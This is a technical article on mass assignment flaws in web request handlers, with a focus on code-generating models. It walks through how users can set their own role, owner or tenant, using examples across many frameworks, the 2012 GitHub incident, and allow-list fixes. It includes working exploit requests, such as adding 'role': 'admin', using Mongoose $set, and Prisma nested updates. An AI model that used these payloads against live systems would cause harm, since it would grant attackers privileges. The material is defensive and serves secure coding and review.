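# Mass assignment in AI-generated request handlers: how users can set their own role, owner or tenant, and how to prevent it

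## What mass assignment is, and why a working handler can contain it

Mass assignment is a defect in which a web application copies many submitted fields into a stored record at once, without controlling which fields may change. A user who is allowed to edit their own name can then also change other fields in the same record, such as their role or the organisation their account belongs to, by adding those fields to the request. Programmers shipped this defect for years before language models wrote code, sometimes in well-known products. It deserves separate attention in generated code because the faulty version is short, does everything the programmer asked for and passes any test that only checks whether editing works.

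A handler is the function that a web server runs when a request arrives at a particular address. The example below is a plausible answer to the instruction "let users edit their profile". It uses Express, a JavaScript web framework, and Sequelize, a database library.

```js
// User columns: id, name, email, role, tenant_id
app.patch("/api/profile", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const user = await User.findByPk(req.user.id);
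  await user.update(req.body);
  res.json(user);
});
```

The `User` class is the data model, which describes a stored record and its columns. Sequelize is an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that reads and writes database rows as program objects. In this handler, `findByPk` fetches the logged-in user's row and `update` changes it. The new values come from `req.body`, the request body, which contains the data that the browser sends with the request. Request binding turns the fields of a request into attributes of an object, and here it happens inside the call to `update`.

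The form has two fields, so an ordinary request carries `{"name": "Ana", "email": "ana@example.com"}`. Sequelize writes the two values to the columns with those names. The server responds with status 200, the HTTP code for success, and a copy of the updated record. Because the handler's last line returns the whole object, the copy also contains `"role": "member"`, and Ana now knows that the column exists. She sends the request again by hand as `{"name": "Ana", "email": "ana@example.com", "role": "admin"}`.

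Ana's login is valid, the row is her own, `role` is a real column, and `admin` is a value it can hold, so the server updates the row and returns 200 again. The page has no field for the role, but it runs in Ana's browser, and the server cannot verify whether a request came from it.

The `role` column is a privileged field, meaning a stored field that affects authority or ownership and that an ordinary user must not set. `tenant_id` is also privileged because it records which customer organisation (tenant) the account belongs to. The usual fix is an allow-list, which names the only fields this operation accepts, in this case `name` and `email`. Every major framework has its own syntax for allow-lists.

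The example is ordinary web code. Adobe's developer documentation page *Mass assignment* has nearly the same one in PHP, where users should be able to edit only their first and last names but the code writes all the submitted data to the users table. Handlers that create records have the same weakness. *Automated Black-box Testing of Mass Assignment Vulnerabilities in RESTful APIs* (Corradini, Pasqua and Ceccato, 2023) uses the example of VAmPI, a small open-source application for managing a library's users and books. Its registration operation documents three fields, `username`, `password` and `email`. The database table has a fourth column, `admin`, and an attacker can set its value by adding `admin` to the registration request. The paper attributes the weakness to frameworks commonly mapping each submitted field to the database column of the same name, typically by default, so that developers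 don't have to write the mapping by hand.

The attacker has to know or guess the column's name. This is usually easy, because names like `role` and `is_admin` are common and many applications include them in responses even when the client didn't request them, as Ana's did.

### The definition and the catalogues

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Mass assignment is listed in MITRE's *CWE-915*, "Improperly Controlled Modification of Dynamically-Determined Object Attributes". The entry describes a product that receives input specifying several attributes to set in an object but "does not properly control which attributes can be modified". The attributes in the profile handler are "dynamically-determined" because the request supplies the names of the columns as well as their values. If the code were `user.name = req.body.name`,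 the programmer would have fixed the column and the request would supply only a value.

The defect has several names, some of which have other meanings. "Mass assignment" was originally the name of a feature in the web framework Ruby on Rails that sets many attributes in one call. Users of Spring MVC and ASP.NET MVC call the defect autobinding, and "overposting" is another synonym. "Object injection" is a less reliable search term because Corradini and colleagues treat it as another name for mass assignment, while MITRE notes that some PHP researchers use it for attacks on the language's `unserialize()` function, which overlap with a different entry, CWE-502. MITRE also files prototype pollution under CWE-915. In that attack, the attacker writes to the shared prototype from which JavaScript objects inherit, which need not involve a database column.

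OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, gave mass assignment its own entry in its 2019 ranking of security risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call an application. OWASP's *API6:2019* (2019) calls an endpoint vulnerable if it converts client parameters into internal object properties without considering how sensitive those properties are. Besides roles, sensitive properties include those that should change only after a process has finished, such as a cash balance after a payment, and those that only the application should set, such as an article's creation time. In one scenario, a ride-sharing service lets users edit their name and age. The matching read request also returns `credit_balance`, so an attacker adds that field to the update with the value 99999 and rides for free. In another, a video site stores the options for a conversion command as a property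 of each video. Because the site has no allow-list of properties that clients may set, an attacker can add a shell command to those options and run code on the server.

In 2023 OWASP merged Mass Assignment and Excessive Data Exposure into one category, Broken Object Property Level Authorization. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* attributes the merger to a shared root cause, the failure to check authorization for individual properties. According to Rapid7's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks 2023* (2023), an endpoint belongs to the merged category if it exposes sensitive properties that an unauthorized user should not read or modify. The profile handler has both faults. Its `update` line accepts a field that Ana must not write, and its last line returns columns that the form did not need.

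Mass assignment is, by its effect, a form of broken access control, the wider class of defects in which an application lets a user do what its policy forbids. But MITRE maps CWE-915 to software and data integrity failures instead, in both the 2021 and 2025 editions of OWASP's list for web applications. A figure for broken access control may therefore exclude mass assignment if the scanner or survey behind it sorts findings by that list.

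The best available count of mass assignment vulnerabilities is small and not specific to generated code. Mazidi, Corradini and Ghafari (2024), in *Mining REST APIs for Potential Mass Assignment Vulnerabilities*, searched the published specifications of 100 APIs for operations and attributes that looked prone to the defect. They found 25 such APIs and confirmed nine vulnerable operations in six of them. The gap between 25 and six is unsurprising because a specification can show that a field is readable and not documented as writable, but only a live request can show whether the server ignores the field when a client sends it.

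### The right record, the wrong field

Reviewers often confuse mass assignment with insecure direct object reference (IDOR), which OWASP calls Broken Object Level Authorization. In an IDOR, the user reaches a record that is not theirs. Suppose the handler had taken the user's number from the address, as in `/api/users/42`, and looked up that row without checking that it belonged to the logged-in user. Ana could then change 42 to 43 and edit a stranger's profile. In mass assignment, she is allowed to access the record but sets a column in it that she should not control. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. At the object level, the attacker manipulates an identifier, while at the property level, the attacker has legitimate access to the object but not to some of its properties.

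The distinction matters because the standard defence against IDOR does not prevent mass assignment. The profile handler takes the identifier from the login session, as a careful reviewer would hope, so a test that logs in as Ana cannot select Ben's profile to edit. The handler passes both the review and the test, but Ana can still change her own role.

Liu and colleagues add two ways of classifying these defects. A violation is vertical if the user gains higher privileges and horizontal if they reach a peer's resources, and it is either read-based or write-based. Ana's promotion to administrator is a vertical, write-based failure at the property level. The same line of code can also produce a horizontal failure if she changes `tenant_id` and reaches another customer's data. A team that classifies by consequences may therefore mistake one defect for several.

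### GitHub, March 2012

The best-known case involved an ownership column. GitHub, the code-hosting service, ran on Rails, which at that time let a single call update any attribute of a record. Willis (2012) explains in *GitHub incidents spawns Rails security debate* that developers could restrict this with an allow-list or a deny-list, but that neither was active by default. The weakness was already known. According to a 2008 article that Willis cites, four of the five most popular Rails applications were open to it.

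On 1 March 2012, a developer named Egor Homakov opened an issue in the Rails project on GitHub and asked whether Rails should force developers to declare which attributes are writable. One participant accused him of trolling. The next day, he used GitHub's own mass assignment flaw to open an issue with a creation date in 3012. Xavier Noria, a Rails developer, still closed the original issue. He replied that the Rails team knew about the behaviour and liked it, and that "it is your responsibility to secure your application".

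GitHub lets users register a public key, and whoever holds the matching private key can then push code as that user. According to GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation*, at 8:49 a.m. Pacific time on 4 March, Homakov exploited the form for users to update their own keys. He added his key to the Rails organisation, then pushed a file to the project as a demonstration. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2012-2055*, the vulnerability record for GitHub Enterprise, identifies the unprotected field as `public_key[user_id]`, which sets the key's owner.

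GitHub released a fix at 9:53, just over an hour later. Its analysis found three compromised accounts, two of which appeared to be proofs of concept, and identified mass assignment as the root cause. GitHub suspended Homakov but reinstated him the same day after finding no malicious intent, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012).

Noria had a point about who was at fault, since GitHub could close the hole in little more than an hour using a mechanism that Rails already had. But some of the most experienced Rails developers had left it open, which is strong evidence that people forget an optional safeguard when it is off by default. The Rails team soon accepted that it should be on by default. Version 3.2.3 switched the allow-list on, as spastorino (2012) announced on 30 March in *[ANN] Rails 3.2.3 has been released!*, though only for newly generated applications.

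The more lasting change moved the check to a different place. dhh (2012), in *Strong parameters*, argued that protection had never belonged in the data model. It belonged in the controller, the part of a Rails application that receives requests and decides what a user may do. A list attached to the model has to serve every operation that touches the record, whereas a list in the controller can be short for the profile page and longer for the administrator's page. The release notes for Ruby on Rails 4.0 made this the standard method and deprecated the older one. (MITRE's entry still recommends the older macros to Rails developers, so anyone who copies its advice into a current project will be following a retired idiom.)

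Under the new default, the Rails equivalent of `user.update(req.body)` raises an exception until the programmer lists the permitted fields. A programmer who forgets the list now sees the feature fail on its first run, whereas before, the mistake had no visible effect. Rails does not check whether the listed fields are safe for users to set, so a programmer who lists `role` gets no warning.

### What the instruction leaves out

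A code model asked to "let users edit their profile" is in a worse position than the GitHub developers were. The request specifies what must work but not which columns must stay fixed. The person who typed it probably did not think of those columns, because users do not see them.

Liu and colleagues offer a definition that makes the gap precise. Let $P$ be the policy that the application's owners intend, which allows or denies each possible request $q$, and let $P_{\text{impl}}$ be the decision that the code actually makes. The application is vulnerable if this set has anything in it:

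$$\{\, q : P(q) = \text{deny and } P_{\text{impl}}(q) = \text{allow} \,\}$$

The policy and the code both allow Ana's first request, which contains `name` and `email`. The code also allows her second request, which the policy denies. A corrected handler that accepts only `name` and `email` would behave the same as the handler above on the first request, the only kind the instruction describes. Someone who tries the feature in a browser therefore cannot tell the two handlers apart. The status code may not distinguish them on the second request either, because a corrected handler that silently drops `role` also returns 200. For this defect, a request counts as allowed only if the column changed.

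In principle, the model could infer the policy from context. Liu and colleagues observe, however, that a web application's intended policy is rarely documented, and that the source code is often its only real specification. In an established project, the model can at least read other handlers, comments, or an administrator's page that changes roles. In a new application, the model is writing the code that will later serve as the specification. A capable model may well infer from the name of a `role` column that users shouldn't be able to set it. The names `plan` and `status` are much less informative, and whether users may write to those columns depends on the business.

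It is also easier to notice when a handler accepts too few fields than when it accepts too many. If the model guesses at a list of allowed fields and leaves out, say, the phone number, users will complain that their new number doesn't save. With no list at all, the form works for every legitimate user. Ordinary feedback, whether from a person clicking through the page or an agent running its own functional tests, therefore pushes towards accepting more fields.

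The handler may even be harmless when it is written. If the `User` table holds only an identifier, a name and an email address, passing on the whole request body doesn't let users set their own role, because the table has no `role` column. Suppose that a week later someone asks for an administrator's page, and the model adds that column. Any user can now become an administrator through the profile handler. The handler's code hasn't changed, so reviewers of the new page have no reason to open it.

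## Framework idioms that write every submitted field

A reviewer can check a handler for mass assignment by following the request body from the line that reads it to the line that writes to the database, and finding where the column names come from. In Ana's profile handler, they came from the keys in her own request. A safe handler takes the names from the program, where they may be method arguments, the properties of a small class, or assignments that the programmer wrote out one by one.

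A framework described as ignoring unknown fields usually ignores only those that match no database column. If Ana sends `favourite_colour` and no column has that name, most frameworks drop the field or raise an error. This protection usually doesn't cover `role`, which is missing from the form but matches a column.

The examples below use the same `User` table (`id`, `name`, `email`, `role` and `tenant_id`) and describe default settings. A project can change most of these settings with a line of configuration, and defaults change between major versions. The documentation for the installed version is therefore worth checking, especially for ASP.NET Core, Express, NestJS, FastAPI, Gin and Spring's JSON handling.

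### Rails and Laravel

```ruby
user.update!(params[:user])                         # raises an error
user.update!(params.expect(user: [:name, :email]))  # writes two columns
user.update!(params[:user].permit!)                 # writes every column sent
```

Rails hands the submitted fields to the handler in an object called `params`, which has a flag, initially false, for whether the program has filtered it. According to Ruby on Rails' *Action Controller Parameters*, passing an unfiltered object to a data model raises `ForbiddenAttributesError`. `permit` returns a copy that holds only the named keys and has the flag set to true. `expect`, the preferred method in current versions, does the same and also checks the shape of the request, so sending text where the program expects a group of fields produces a 400 response instead of a server error. Older code chains `require(:user).permit(:name,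 :email)`, which handles malformed input less well but protects `role` equally well.

When Ana adds `role` to her request, both `permit` and `expect` drop it. With `permit`, Rails also logs the stray key in development and test, or raises an exception if the project sets `action_on_unpermitted_parameters` to `:raise`. In the Rails source code, `expect` calls the same filter without passing that setting along, so a team that relies on `:raise` to expose stray fields in its tests will get no exception from `expect`.

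The unsafe Rails idioms avoid the error without naming any fields. `permit!` sets the flag to true without removing anything. `to_unsafe_h` converts the object to an ordinary hash, which has no flag for the data model to check. Setting `permit_all_parameters` to true in the configuration switches off the protection for the whole application. `except(:role)` removes `role` but leaves the flag false, so the error remains. Code that uses it therefore tends to add `permit!` as well, creating a deny-list that lets through every privileged column except `role`. `permit(preferences: {})` exposes less, but it accepts any key inside `preferences`. That is harmless if the column holds a colour scheme, but some applications keep feature flags there.

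A correct `permit` call can still name the wrong field. Brakeman's *Mass Assignment*, from the documentation of a security scanner for Rails, calls foreign keys such as `account_id` likely unsafe to permit, because a user could manipulate records that belong to other accounts. Ruby on Rails' *Strong Parameters* recommends the usual controller layout, in which the create and update operations share a private method containing the list of permitted fields, so a mistake in the list affects both. A field that a user may legitimately choose only at creation then stays writable afterwards, unless the programmer also follows the page's suggestion to vary the list by user.

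Laravel, a PHP framework, also blocks the shortest version at first, but it keeps its list on the data model.

```php
$user->update($request->all());        // safe or unsafe, depending on the User class

$user->update($request->validate([     // passes on two fields
    'name'  => 'required|max:255',
    'email' => 'required|email',
]));
```

`$request->all()` returns everything the user sent. Whether `role` reaches the database depends on a property of the model class, which is defined in another file. Laravel requires each model to declare either `$fillable`, an allow-list, or `$guarded`, a deny-list, before several fields can be set at once. If the class has neither, the call fails with an error that Tutorialspoint's *What is Fillable Attribute in a Laravel model?* reproduces: "Add [name] to fillable property to allow mass assignment on [App\Models\Student]". Once `$fillable` exists,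 Laravel silently discards any field not listed there. Calling `preventSilentlyDiscardingAttributes` makes Laravel throw an exception instead, which most projects would want only on developers' machines.

The other way to make the message disappear is `protected $guarded = [];`, which makes every column writable. Laravel permits this but advises programmers to build by hand every array they then pass to `fill`, `create` or `update`. An empty `$guarded` is therefore safe with `validate`, as in the second call above, but with `$request->all()` it has the same flaw as Ana's handler. A reviewer has to read both the model and the handler to tell whether the code is safe. Laravel 13 also lets programmers write `#[Fillable]`, `#[Guarded]` and `#[Unguarded]` above the class. Laravel Daily's *PHP Attributes in Laravel 13* describes these as optional, and Laravel's version 13 reference page *trait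 GuardsAttributes* still lists the old properties, so new projects may use either syntax. A search for `$guarded = []` alone will miss unprotected classes that use `#[Unguarded]`.

A `$guarded` property that names individual columns leaves every other column writable, including any added later. It has also been harder to implement correctly. Laravel's *Security Release* for versions 6.18.35 and 7.24.0 fixed a bug in which requests containing nested JSON column expressions could cause unexpected updates on models with such a list. MITRE advises programmers in any language to prefer allow-lists to deny-lists where possible.

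Neither property protects a query that updates rows directly:

```php
User::where('id', $id)->update($request->all());   // ignores $fillable and $guarded
```

In *Model Mass Assignment*, a thread on the Laracasts forum, TheFox describes this problem in a blog whose `Post` class guarded `user_id`. The column changed anyway, and TheFox points out that anyone can add a `user_id` input to the page with the browser's developer tools. Laravel sends a query of this form straight to the database without loading the records as objects, so the code that checks the two properties never runs. The unprotected line is almost identical to the protected version, and a model asked to "make this update more efficient" could easily produce it. `forceFill` also skips the check, by design. The blog Laravel Security Audit has a sensible rule of thumb: `forceFill` is acceptable in administrators' code but counts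 as a finding anywhere on the path of an ordinary request.

Laravel keeps its list of assignable fields on the model, which has the same weakness that led Rails to move its own list into the controller. If an administrator's page needs to set `role`, adding `role` to the model's `$fillable` list fixes the page, but it also lets users set `role` through every other handler that passes `$request->all()` to the same model. Each handler can prevent this by validating the request and passing on only the validated fields, because a field then has to appear in the handler's rules as well as in `$fillable`.

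### Django REST framework

```python
class ProfileSerializer(serializers.ModelSerializer):
    class Meta:
        model = User
        fields = "__all__"             # unsafe: every column
        # fields = ["name", "email"]   # safe
```

Django REST framework is the usual library for building APIs on Django, a Python web framework. Its serializers are input schemas that also control the output. A `ModelSerializer` derives its fields from the data model, and the programmer has to set `fields` or `exclude` before it will run. This resembles the Rails requirement, except that the programmer can set `fields` to `"__all__"`, which includes every field in the model. Tutorials often do this. *Effectively Using Django REST Framework Serializers* uses the setting in its simple example, a table of films. There, the worst outcome is a false box-office figure, but on Django's built-in `User` class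 the same line makes the `is_staff` and `is_superuser` columns writable.

A serializer silently drops keys it has no field for. This doesn't protect `role` when the serializer uses `"__all__"`, because it then has a field for `role`.

In Django REST framework, the standard way to make a serializer show privileged columns but ignore them in input is `read_only_fields = ["role", "tenant"]`. Fields are writable by default, so combining this list with `fields = "__all__"` creates a deny-list for writing, and any column added later starts out writable. The setting also has no effect on fields declared separately in the serializer's body, as people often do to change a field's format. Those fields need `read_only=True` in their own declarations. The foreign key appears in the JSON as `tenant`, although its column is `tenant_id`, so a test that sends `tenant_id` will change nothing even if the handler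 is vulnerable.

Django's own form class for data models, `ModelForm`, also accepts `fields = "__all__"`. Django processes every field the form class declares, whether or not the page displays it. Programmers sometimes pair this setting with a page template that shows only the name and email boxes, which makes the template look like the list of permitted fields.

### Spring, ASP.NET Core, FastAPI and Gin

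In these frameworks, a handler declares the type of data it expects, and the framework fills in an object of that type from the request. The type's fields serve as the allow-list. A program that has one class for the table and a smaller one for the request is safe, but the shortest program uses the table's class for both, so a request can set fields such as role or owner.

```java
@PostMapping("/api/users")
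User create(@RequestBody User user) {                // User is the database entity
    return users.save(user);
}

record NewUser(String name, String email) {}         // a safe type for the body
```

This example uses Spring, the main web framework for Java. `@RequestBody` makes Spring convert the JSON in the request body into a `User`, and the Jackson library then sets every property that the class exposes, including `role`. Spring Boot, the standard way to configure Spring, makes Jackson skip keys with no matching property. The safe version takes a `NewUser`, creates a `User` from its two values and sets the role in the program.

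Data from HTML forms reaches the object through a different mechanism. By default, as Spring warns, it can set all public properties of the object and of objects nested inside it, so a parameter called `tenant.plan` may change the tenant's record even when the form has no tenant fields. Spring's *Data Binding* describes two ways of filling the object. Property binding goes through the keys in the user's input and looks for a matching setter for each, so the user chooses the names. Constructor binding goes through the constructor's parameters, which the programmer chose, and looks each one up in the input. For web requests Spring recommends immutable classes, such as Java records, because "a constructor naturally constrains binding to expected inputs". Spring may use both methods on a class that has setters as well as a constructor, so adding a constructor to an entity is not enough. If the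 programmer copies `role` into a Java record, the user can still set it.

Some Spring projects have no handler to review because they use Spring Data REST, an optional library that automatically exposes create and update operations for the application's database classes. Those operations accept the classes' properties as input.

ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework, has the same pair of versions under different names.

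```csharp
[HttpPost("users")]
public async Task<IActionResult> Create(User user) {   // User is the database entity
    _db.Users.Add(user);
    await _db.SaveChangesAsync();
    return Ok();
}

public record NewUser(string Name, string Email);      // a safe type for the body
```

.NET programmers call the small class a view model or a DTO (data transfer object). The JSON converter fills in the properties that match keys in the request and skips the other keys. For forms, a handler can load the existing record and call `TryUpdateModelAsync(user, "", u => u.Name, u => u.Email)`, which updates only the properties listed in the call.

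In both Java and C#, a careful programmer gets one accidental warning, but only on updates. If the handler converts the request body to a new `User` and saves it over the old row, an ordinary request that omits `role` either blanks the column or fails because the column can't be empty. The tempting fix is to have the page send back the complete record, including `role`. The feature then works, but the handler is still vulnerable, and the page now depends on a field that the server should refuse. Handlers that create records produce no such warning, which is a reason to read them first.

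In Python, much depends on which ORM the project uses. FastAPI checks request bodies with Pydantic, a library whose classes list the expected fields and, by default, drop all others; setting `extra="forbid"` makes them return an error instead. SQLAlchemy, the most common Python ORM, has data models that FastAPI will not accept as a body type, so the programmer has to write a second class in any case and will probably put only the form's fields in it. SQLModel combines the two libraries, and with it one class can describe both the table and the request:

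```python
class User(SQLModel, table=True):
    id: int | None = Field(default=None, primary_key=True)
    name: str
    email: str
    role: str = "member"
    tenant_id: int | None = None

@app.post("/users")
def create(user: User, db: Session = Depends(get_db)):   # accepts role and tenant_id
    db.add(user)
    db.commit()
```

The default value for `role` applies only when the request omits that field, so it doesn't stop users from setting their own role. The fix is to define a `UserCreate` class with only two fields and have the handler build the `User` from it.

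Update handlers in Python often copy values in a loop:

```python
for key, value in data.items():
    setattr(user, key, value)
```

The loop is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. If the handler's signature says `data: dict`, or if `data` came from `await request.json()`, the keys are the user's. If `data` came from `profile.model_dump(exclude_unset=True)`, where `profile` belongs to a class with only a name and an email address, nothing else can get through. (`exclude_unset` leaves out the fields that the user did not send, so that they keep their old values. Its name suggests a security filter, which it isn't.)

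Go developers commonly pair Gin, a web framework, with GORM, an ORM. The usual update handler loads the row into a struct and then decodes the request over it.

```go
db.First(&user, currentUserID)
c.ShouldBindJSON(&user)          // overwrites every field named in the body
db.Save(&user)
```

Fields that the request omits keep their database values, so ordinary updates work and the programmer doesn't get the warning that Java and C# programmers get. The decoder also fills in the record's own identifier if the body contains one. Ana can therefore send somebody else's `id`, and `Save` writes her loaded record, with her changes, over that person's row. The first line correctly looked up the record using the identity from her login, but the second line replaced that identity. The fix is to decode into a separate struct that has only `Name` and `Email` and to write those two fields with `db.Model(&user).Select("Name",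 "Email").Updates(input)`. Tagging the field `json:"-"` also keeps `role` out of the decoder, but it also removes `role` from every response, including the administrator's.

### Express with Mongoose, Prisma or Sequelize

Express parses a request's JSON and gives the handler an ordinary JavaScript object, without converting it to a declared type. The handler can pass that object to any database library.

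```js
await User.create(req.body);                              // Mongoose or Sequelize
await User.findByIdAndUpdate(req.user.id, req.body);      // Mongoose

await prisma.user.update({                                // Prisma
  where: { id: req.user.id },
  data: { ...req.body },
});

Object.assign(user, req.body);                            // Mongoose or Sequelize
await user.save();
```

All four write `role`. The three dots, JavaScript's object spread, copy every key from one object to another, and `Object.assign` does likewise. Either can give the impression that the programmer has built a new object with some thought about its contents. The safe version needs one extra line:

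```js
const { name, email } = req.body;
await prisma.user.update({ where: { id: req.user.id }, data: { name, email } });
```

Sequelize can also take the list as an option, `user.update(req.body, { fields: ["name", "email"] })`, which repairs the profile handler without restructuring it.

When a handler creates a record by spreading the request body into an object, the position of the spread determines whether the user can override a default. `{ ...req.body, role: "member" }` always sets the role to `member`, because later properties overwrite earlier ones. `{ role: "member", ...req.body }` lets the user replace it. The first version protects only `role`, so the user can still set other fields such as `tenant_id`.

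Deny-lists are weaker in this stack than they look, because the database libraries interpret some keys as instructions. If a handler runs `delete req.body.role` and passes the rest to Mongoose's `findByIdAndUpdate`, Ana can send `{"$set": {"role": "admin"}}`. The body has no top-level `role` to delete, and Mongoose treats `$set` as a MongoDB update operator. The problem is wider in Prisma, whose `data` argument also accepts changes to related records. If the data model links users to tenants, a body with `{"tenant": {"update": {"plan": "enterprise"}}}` edits the tenant's row through the profile page. Copying only `name` and `email` from the body prevents both attacks.

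### Code that looks filtered

Much generated code contains something between the request and the database that resembles an allow-list. TypeScript supplies the commonest example.

```ts
interface ProfileUpdate { name: string; email: string }

const data = req.body as ProfileUpdate;
await prisma.user.update({ where: { id: userId }, data });
```

TypeScript is JavaScript with type annotations, which the compiler checks and then deletes. The `interface` doesn't exist when the server runs, so `data` is the same object as `req.body`, with whatever Ana put in it. But an editor will show a reviewer only two properties on `data`. The same goes for a handler that declares `Request<{}, {}, ProfileUpdate>` or annotates its parameter. In Java, C#, Go and FastAPI, the declared type of the body determines which fields get in, so a reviewer used to one of those may well trust the TypeScript annotation.

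NestJS, a TypeScript framework, can check request bodies at run time with its `ValidationPipe`. The programmer writes a class and marks its properties with rules such as `@IsEmail()`. By default, the pipe checks the properties that have rules and passes all the others through. It removes the others only with `new ValidationPipe({ whitelist: true })`, and returns an error for them if the programmer also sets `forbidNonWhitelisted: true`. Neither option has any effect if the handler declares its body as an `interface` or a Prisma-generated type, because no class exists at run time and the pipe passes the body through untouched.

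Another pattern checks the data properly and then ignores the result:

```php
$request->validate(['name' => 'required', 'email' => 'required|email']);
$user->update($request->all());
```

The first line rejects a missing name or a malformed address and returns the fields that passed, but the code discards that result and the second line uses the unfiltered request. Laravel's *Validation* describes `validated()` and `safe()->only([...])`, which return only validated data, and a handler that uses either is sound as long as no rule mentions `role`. The same mistake is possible in JavaScript with Zod, a validation library whose objects drop undeclared keys by default. `schema.parse(req.body)` returns a filtered copy and leaves `req.body` unchanged, so a handler that calls `parse` and then saves `req.body` still saves the undeclared keys. Validation rules on the table's own class, such as Java's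 `@Valid` or Go's `binding:"required"`, are limited too, because they can check that `admin` is a well-formed role but not whether Ana may assign it to herself.

Mongoose's strict mode, on by default, drops any key that the schema does not declare, such as `favourite_colour`. It does not stop a user from setting `role`, because the application needs that field and the schema declares it. Prisma raises an error for an unknown key instead of dropping it, but it also accepts `role` if the schema declares it.

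Spring's `setAllowedFields("name", "email")` and ASP.NET Core's `[Bind("Name,Email")]` limit which fields a request can set, but only when the data comes from an HTML form. They don't affect JSON bodies, which a separate converter reads. If a programmer or an agent changes a form page into an API that accepts JSON, the filter stays in the code and the handler still works, but the fields are no longer limited. FastAPI's `response_model` can be misleading in a similar way. It removes undeclared fields from the response, so Ana no longer sees `role` in the reply, but it doesn't affect what the handler wrote.

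The unsafe pattern that looks most like a safe one is a real allow-list that a tool generated from the table. Rails' scaffold generator permits every attribute that the programmer named when creating the model. ASP.NET's scaffolding for MVC controllers writes a `[Bind]` annotation containing all the entity's properties. In TypeScript, the `drizzle-zod` package turns a table definition into a Zod schema, and NestJS's generator defines the update class as a partial copy of the creation class, so a `role` field meant for an administrator's creation form carries over to updates. In Python, a `UserUpdate` class may inherit from a shared `UserBase` that contains `role`. In each case the framework enforces the list, but `role` is on it. A reviewer therefore has to check every field on the list, including inherited ones, against what this particular caller should be able to change, because no framework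 can determine that.

### Which stacks make the unsafe version the shortest

Rails raises an exception if a handler passes the submitted fields straight to the data model, and Laravel does so if the class declares neither `$fillable` nor `$guarded`. The shortest fixes, `permit!` in Rails and an empty `$guarded` in Laravel, are unsafe because they allow every field. Django REST framework requires an explicit choice of fields but accepts `"__all__"`, which is shorter than any list of more than one field. In Spring, ASP.NET Core, SQLModel and Gin, the shortest handler reuses the table's class for the request, so it writes a submitted `role`. In Express, the shortest handler passes the request body straight to the data model and also writes `role`, but the safe version is only one line longer.

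Language models probably produce this defect least often in Rails and most often in Express and in Gin's update handlers. An agent that runs its own code gets an error from Rails that it has to respond to, whereas the Express handler works on the first try. This is an inference from the frameworks' defaults, not from measured rates in generated code.

This ordering may not hold. Models reproduce the conventions of the code they learned from, and those can be safer than the shortest program. Java and C# projects, for example, often have a layer of request classes, and a model may write one without being asked. Error messages can have the opposite effect, because a model may choose the quickest fix, which in Rails and Laravel is the unsafe one. A fair test would be to ask a model for the same feature on the same table in each stack, then send the extra field to each handler. FastAPI allows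 an especially clean comparison, because switching from SQLAlchemy to SQLModel changes whether the table's class can also serve as the request's class but keeps the web framework the same.

| Framework | Unsafe idiom | Protection | Default for a field the form lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rails | `update(params[:user].permit!)` | `params.expect(user: [:name, :email])` | Error if the code lists nothing; otherwise drops unlisted fields |
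| Laravel | `update($request->all())` with `$guarded = []` | `$fillable`, plus `validated()` in the handler | Error if the class has no list; otherwise discards fields outside `$fillable` |
| Django REST framework | `fields = "__all__"` | Explicit `fields`; `read_only_fields` for columns to display | Writes `role` if the serializer includes it; ignores unknown keys |
| Spring | Entity as `@RequestBody` | A record with the permitted fields | Writes `role`; Spring Boot ignores unknown keys |
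| ASP.NET Core | Entity as the handler's parameter | View model; `TryUpdateModelAsync` with named properties for forms | Writes `role`; ignores unknown keys |
| FastAPI with SQLModel | Table class as the body; `setattr` loop over a `dict` | Separate Pydantic or SQLModel class for the request | Writes `role`; a separate class drops undeclared keys |
| Gin with GORM | `ShouldBindJSON(&user)`, then `Save` | Separate struct; `Select("Name", "Email")` | Writes `role`; ignores unknown keys |
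| Express with Mongoose | `create(req.body)`; `findByIdAndUpdate(id, req.body)` | `const { name, email } = req.body` | Writes `role`; strict mode drops unknown keys |
| Express with Prisma | `data: { ...req.body }` | `data: { name, email }` | Writes `role`; error for unknown keys |
| Express with Sequelize | `user.update(req.body)` | `{ fields: ["name", "email"] }` as the second argument | Writes `role`; ignores unknown keys |
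| NestJS | `ValidationPipe` without options, then saving the body | `whitelist: true` and a class that omits `role` | Passes all extra fields to the handler |

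## Deciding which fields a caller may write

A framework can enforce an allow-list, but somebody has to decide what goes on it. That depends on the operation as much as on the column. Ana supplies her own email address when she signs up, an administrator may correct it later, and no caller should ever send the date on which her account began. A single list for the whole table can't express those rules, so it is better to work through the operations one at a time:

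1. List every column, reading from the database or its migrations. Forms and existing input schemas are poor starting points because they leave out the columns that users never see.
2. For each operation, mark who supplies each column's value: the user, the server or an administrator. If the operation should leave a column alone, mark it as unchanged.
3. Write one input schema per operation, containing only what the caller supplies.
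4. Set the remaining values in server code.

### A worked matrix for a users table

The table below has ten columns, with `org_id` in place of the earlier `tenant_id`. Three operations write to it.

| Column | Sign-up | Self-edit | Administrator edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `id` | Server: the database generates it | Unchanged; the session selects the row | Unchanged; the address selects the row |
| `email` | User | Unchanged; separate operation with confirmation | Administrator |
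| `name` | User | User | Administrator |
| `password_hash` | Server: hash of the submitted password | Unchanged; separate operation | Unchanged |
| `role` | Server: `member` | Unchanged | Administrator |
| `is_verified` | Server: `false` | Unchanged | Server: `false` if `email` changes |
| `credits` | Server: 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged; separate operation |
| `org_id` | Server: empty, or copied from an invitation | Unchanged | Unchanged |
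| `created_at` | Server: current time | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `avatar_url` | Server: empty | User | Administrator |

The cells marked "User" or "Administrator" become the input schemas. In Zod they look like this, followed by the sign-up handler:

```js
const SignUp = z.object({
  name: z.string().min(1),
  email: z.email(),
  password: z.string().min(12),
});
const SelfEdit = z.object({
  name: z.string().min(1),
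  avatar_url: z.url(),
}).partial();                        // every field is optional
const AdminEdit = z.object({
  name: z.string().min(1),
  email: z.email(),
  role: z.enum(["member", "admin"]),
  avatar_url: z.url(),
}).partial();

app.post("/api/signup", async (req, res) => {
  const input = SignUp.parse(req.body);
  const user = await prisma.user.create({
    data: {
      name: input.name,
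      email: input.email,
      password_hash: await hashPassword(input.password),
      role: "member",
      is_verified: false,
      credits: 0,
      org_id: null,
    },
  });
  res.status(201).json({ id: user.id, name: user.name });
});
```
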